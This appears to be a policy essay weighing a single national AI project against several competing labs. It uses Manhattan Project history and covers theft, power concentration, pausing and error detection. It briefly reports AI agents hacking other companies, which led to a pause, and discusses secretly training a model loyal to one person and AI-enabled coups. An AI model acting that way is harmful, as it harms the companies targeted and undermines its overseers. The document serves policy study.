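Thierer objects on the assumption that a public owner would choose one approach, but the Manhattan Project pursued several. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, and in 1942 nobody knew how to separate enough of it. The project's leaders dropped one method, the centrifuge, late that year. They then built one plant that separated the uranium with magnets and another that forced uranium gas through fine barriers. The two plants cost about $990 million, more than half of the project's spending through 1945. At the same time, other teams built reactors to make plutonium, another material for a bomb.

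The Manhattan Project first treated its methods of separating uranium as alternatives, then combined them as stages of one process. In 1944 it added a third plant, which used heat. By 1945 this plant was raising the share of uranium-235 to almost 0.9 percent, the barrier plant was raising it further, and the magnets were bringing it above 80 percent. A single owner could order the plants to pass partly enriched uranium to one another as soon as the engineers saw that this would save time, whereas rival companies would have had little reason to do so.

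An AI project could likewise develop several kinds of model and combine the best parts. The uranium engineers could measure exactly how much each plant had enriched the uranium. The AI project's managers would have a harder job, because no test shows as clearly whether one AI system is safer than another.

The United States later set up rival laboratories under one owner. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was not working hard enough on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. He and fellow physicist Ernest Lawrence campaigned for a second laboratory, which opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for both laboratories, and the University of California managed them.

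Los Alamos did not need the new laboratory at Livermore for the breakthrough that had inspired its creation. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's own first two tests, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than planned.

In 1956 Teller offered the navy a lighter and more powerful warhead for its submarine missiles than Los Alamos was willing to promise, and Livermore delivered it by 1960. Inspectors later found that a safety device in many of these warheads could jam and stop them from exploding. One case isn't enough to establish that competition between the laboratories caused the fault, but such faults are to be expected when a laboratory wins work by promising more than its rival.

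Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's work, which became more important after the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. They still compete for assignments. In 2007, for example, the government chose Livermore's design for a new warhead over one from Los Alamos, although Congress soon stopped funding the warhead.

The two nuclear examples kept different kinds of competition. The uranium plants used different methods to supply the same bomb. Los Alamos and Livermore competed for prestige and future work, so each stood to lose if the other did better. An AI project could copy either arrangement. If its director promised all the chips to whichever team finished first, the teams would have the same reason to skip tests that private labs have now. If each team instead earned chips by finding dangerous faults in the other's models, both would have a reason to be careful.

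## How a single project affects theft, abuse of power and the ability to pause

The race models describe how fast labs develop AI and how careful they are. They leave out the possibility that a foreign intelligence service copies the winning AI, or that the people who control it use it against their own country. Most race models also can't show who could stop if something went wrong.

### Theft of models and methods

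Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to develop it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole the weights could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race.

The research organisation RAND grades protection against theft on five levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at about level 3 in 2026. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were just finishing level 2. Both are estimates, not audit results, but if either is right, a determined state could probably break in. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of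 their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in May 2026, so even a government would have little experience of applying level 5 to AI.

Anthropic had several security lapses in early 2026. In March it revealed information about its Mythos Preview model by mistake and exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. None of these incidents involved the theft of model weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a competent thief would try to keep the theft secret.

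A merged project could get help that private labs lack, such as classified intelligence about foreign hackers. Competition may also discourage strong security, which is expensive and slows researchers down. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer recommends security level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field has to adopt it. A merger would remove the domestic part of this problem, as would a law requiring every lab to reach level 4.

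Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, which spies might attack before its defences were in place. If the project grew much larger than the labs it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

Suppose a criminal gang has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a model from any one of three labs. If the attempts are independent, the gang has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one model. Against a single project with state protection, its chance might be 2 percent. Chinese intelligence might have a 40 percent chance against each lab, or 78 percent overall. If merging the labs led it to try much harder, it might still have a 60 percent chance against the single project.

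In this made-up example, the merger stops nearly all theft by criminals but reduces the risk from China by less than a quarter. Forethought likewise thinks a merger would do more to keep models from smaller groups than from China. If China wanted only the best lab's model, the merger would instead raise its chance of success from 40 to 60 percent.

Thieves may be able to get what they need from a lab's research methods, without stealing its model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways to steal these methods. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit careless or disloyal staff. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods could be as useful as tripling the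 number of chips, approximately.

The main defence against leaks is to divide a lab into compartments so that few people know everything. This conflicts with one reason for merging labs, which is to let their researchers share what they know. A merged project could keep each lab's discoveries separate and lose some of the gain in speed, or it could share them, and then perhaps three times as many people could leak any one of them.

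Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They also argue that a rival can keep up with a national project if it can steal from it, but may attack before the project is finished if it can't. Three well-guarded labs would face much the same dilemma, although a single site is easier to destroy than several. A single project could reduce this weakness by spreading out its data centres, but it would then have more places to guard.

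### Power without a domestic rival

With several labs, anyone who tried to misuse the best AI system would face competitors with systems nearly as good. Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup easier. The project's staff could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and few outside experts would be able to discover this. Without competitors, the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. It would also probably be closer to the White House, because a president has limited time and can supervise one project more closely than several.

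A government could try to prevent this by limiting the project's powers and letting private companies sell access to its models. But only a policy would keep the project's best models on sale, whereas a private lab would lose customers if it stopped selling its own. Forethought had seen no plan for a single project that seemed anywhere near robust enough, which is the main reason it tentatively thinks centralising would do more harm than good.

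That view also depends on how likely other disasters are. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which it describes as lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept all its claims about power and still prefer a merger, if they thought a merger would make loss of control less likely.

People who worry about a single project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives immense power to those who use it and corrupts them. They argue that people and organisations behave fairly well partly because they depend on one another. A project strong enough to take over the world would no longer depend on anyone, and it would attract people who wanted that kind of power. Even if its leaders were kind, everyone else would live at their mercy.

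Several projects would reduce this danger, although a few labs could still collude. The comparison to the Ring assumes that the first project to succeed would become far stronger than everyone else. If competitors caught up within months, no one would hold that much power for long. A single project might still be the lesser evil if competing labs could not agree on safety.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the beliefs of people who want to race. If superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would give one country a decisive military advantage over all others, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country. An American victory meant to save democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States, especially if the project had worked in haste, in secret and without public debate.

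This is a stronger argument against racing than against merging, since it applies equally to a private lab that wins. Having several labs protects people only if the second-best lab is close enough to the best one to resist it. Forethought suggests ways to keep it close, such as requiring the leader to sell its competitors any model that took a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

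### Shareholders or the state

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, and the companies could put some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. This would split power between the companies and the government, and give foreign investors less reason to sabotage the work.

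Bostrom also thinks this would be fairer than nationalisation. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude everyone else from ownership. If all Americans had equal stakes, the Gini coefficient for ownership worldwide would be about 0.96 (0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality). Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for the world's existing share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

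The difference is small. Owning shares is also not the same as having control. Bostrom describes a company with three kinds of share, which carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1 percent of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the basic model doesn't guarantee it.

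Bostrom's proposal is an alternative to nationalisation that takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, the government could hinder the company's competitors and let it buy them without antitrust enforcement. The result would be a national champion with foreign shareholders and no domestic competitor to expose abuse.

Private labs already give a few people a great deal of power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares their chief executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that company boards were not designed to govern political power. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. If the first AGI project might end up running the world, Forethought therefore weakly prefers that a government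 lead it rather than a company. It would prefer several democracies to one.

A public project could also have checks that private labs lack. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending for Congress, and an inspector general with the power to demand documents. Neither is likely to have enough AI expertise, so the project might need its own special inspector. Its board could be modeled on the one that oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities, which has five Senate-approved members, at most three of them from the same party. Staff could challenge decisions anonymously through a representative. Schneier and Sanders also expect Congress to oversee public labs more rigorously than investors oversee private ones.

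The history of the Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that legislators could oversee a single AI project. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures still often lack the access and expertise to check how governments use AI. As AI replaces officials and soldiers, fewer people will also be able to refuse an illegal order. The R Street Institute expects central control to reward companies for pleasing politicians.

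Forethought points out that a government can use its police and army to take over a private lab that becomes too powerful. If the government runs the lab itself, no one else in the country can do the same to the government. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends making any single project "coup-proof". It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to seize power.

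Oversight by courts, auditors and legislators doesn't require a merger, since Congress could give inspectors the same powers over private labs as over a merged project. But merging the labs into a state project would remove any independent company that could refuse the government's terms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the public debate about state control to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company. This check is limited because the government can turn to another lab.

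### Stopping in time

A single decision-maker can stop all of a country's frontier AI development at once, while separate labs would need a common rule or an agreement to do so. Separate labs may also abandon their own limits under competitive pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead. A single project could decide in advance which dangerous abilities would halt its work, without worrying about domestic competitors.

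In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, even junior technical staff could halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the United States set up for intelligence reports in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A saboteur could misuse such broad authority to stop work, but an initial halt would be short unless senior staff extended it.

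A project that is able to pause may still be unwilling to. Forethought thinks a pause could be politically harder for a project that a government created to beat China. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of being overtaken could lead such a project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

A pause would also reduce the country's lead more if it had only one project. Stopping that project for three months would shrink a seven-month lead over China to four, whereas if one of three equal labs stopped, the other two could preserve the lead. Separate labs therefore have an advantage when only one lab's model has a fault. If every frontier model is dangerous, all development has to stop, which either a single project or a common rule could achieve.

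The trust a project's leaders need before they will stop depends on how much they want to win. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, with payoffs chosen to fit that description, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than an 11 percent chance of doing the same.

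Suppose a national project's leaders want victory so badly that racing alone is worth 9 to them instead of 2. They would hold back only if they thought the chance was above 50 percent. Private labs may also be desperate to win, but a government can overrule them more easily than it can abandon its own policy.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether a single project would be more willing to pause than competing firms. According to Daniel Ellsberg, the Manhattan Project kept taking risks after Germany's defeat was certain. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its agents hacked into other companies, even though it had strong competitors, so competition doesn't prevent every pause. But OpenAI stopped after an accident, and it might be much harder for a lab to stop because of a warning that could turn out to be wrong.

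### Finding mistakes

A single project might use one safety method for everything it builds, so one hidden flaw could affect every system. Separate labs can try different methods and expose each other's failures. But each extra lab that builds a very powerful system increases the chance that someone builds a dangerous one.

Suppose each lab's system has a 20 percent chance of a dangerous flaw that its developers miss. Flaws occur independently across labs' systems, and each independent team that checks a system has a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw. The table gives the chance that an undetected flaw leads to disaster.

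| Arrangement | If only the first system can cause a disaster | If any lab's system can |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs that don't check each other | 20% | 49% |
| Three labs, each checked by the other two | 5% | 14% |
| One project with no independent checks | 20% | 20% |
| One project checked by two independent teams | 5% | 5% |

A single project does at least as well as three labs if its own reviewers are as good and as independent as competitors would be. If it has no such reviewers, three labs that check each other are safer.

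Reviewers inside a project can examine a model during training, but the project's director may be able to overrule or dismiss them. A competing lab is outside that director's control, but it usually sees only the finished product. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as employees at every frontier lab. Such evaluators would have some of the insiders' access and some of the competitor's independence, and they could work in separate labs or in a single project.

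The example probably exaggerates how independent the labs are. They hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other's published work, so they may all overlook the same flaw. A single project could also pursue several methods, but Hastings-Woodhouse would let its separate safety teams merge if one direction looked especially promising. If the project's leaders chose the wrong direction, no other domestic lab would still be working on the alternatives.

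### Evidence that could change the answer

Some of these disagreements turn on things that governments and researchers could observe. The following results would make one side's case stronger.

| Issue | Would favour a single project | Would favour several labs |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Private labs can't reach level 4 even with state help and a legal duty to do so | Several labs reach level 4 or higher, or attacks increase sharply after a merger |
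| Abuse of power | Inspectors and legislators get full access to secret government AI programmes and stop misuse | Officials hide misuse from Congress, while competing labs expose it |
| Pausing | Labs drop their safety limits when a competitor gets close, and regulators can't stop them | A common rule makes all labs pause, or a state AI programme ignores its own limits |
| Mistakes | Internal reviewers find the most serious flaws, and managers act on their findings | Competitors find serious flaws that a lab's own reviewers missed |

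A government could test the first of these before merging the labs, by requiring every lab to reach level 4 and helping them do it. It could also give inspectors full access to its existing secret AI programmes to see whether they can stop misuse. Testing those checks for the first time on a single project would be much riskier, because officials who abused the project would also control much of the evidence.
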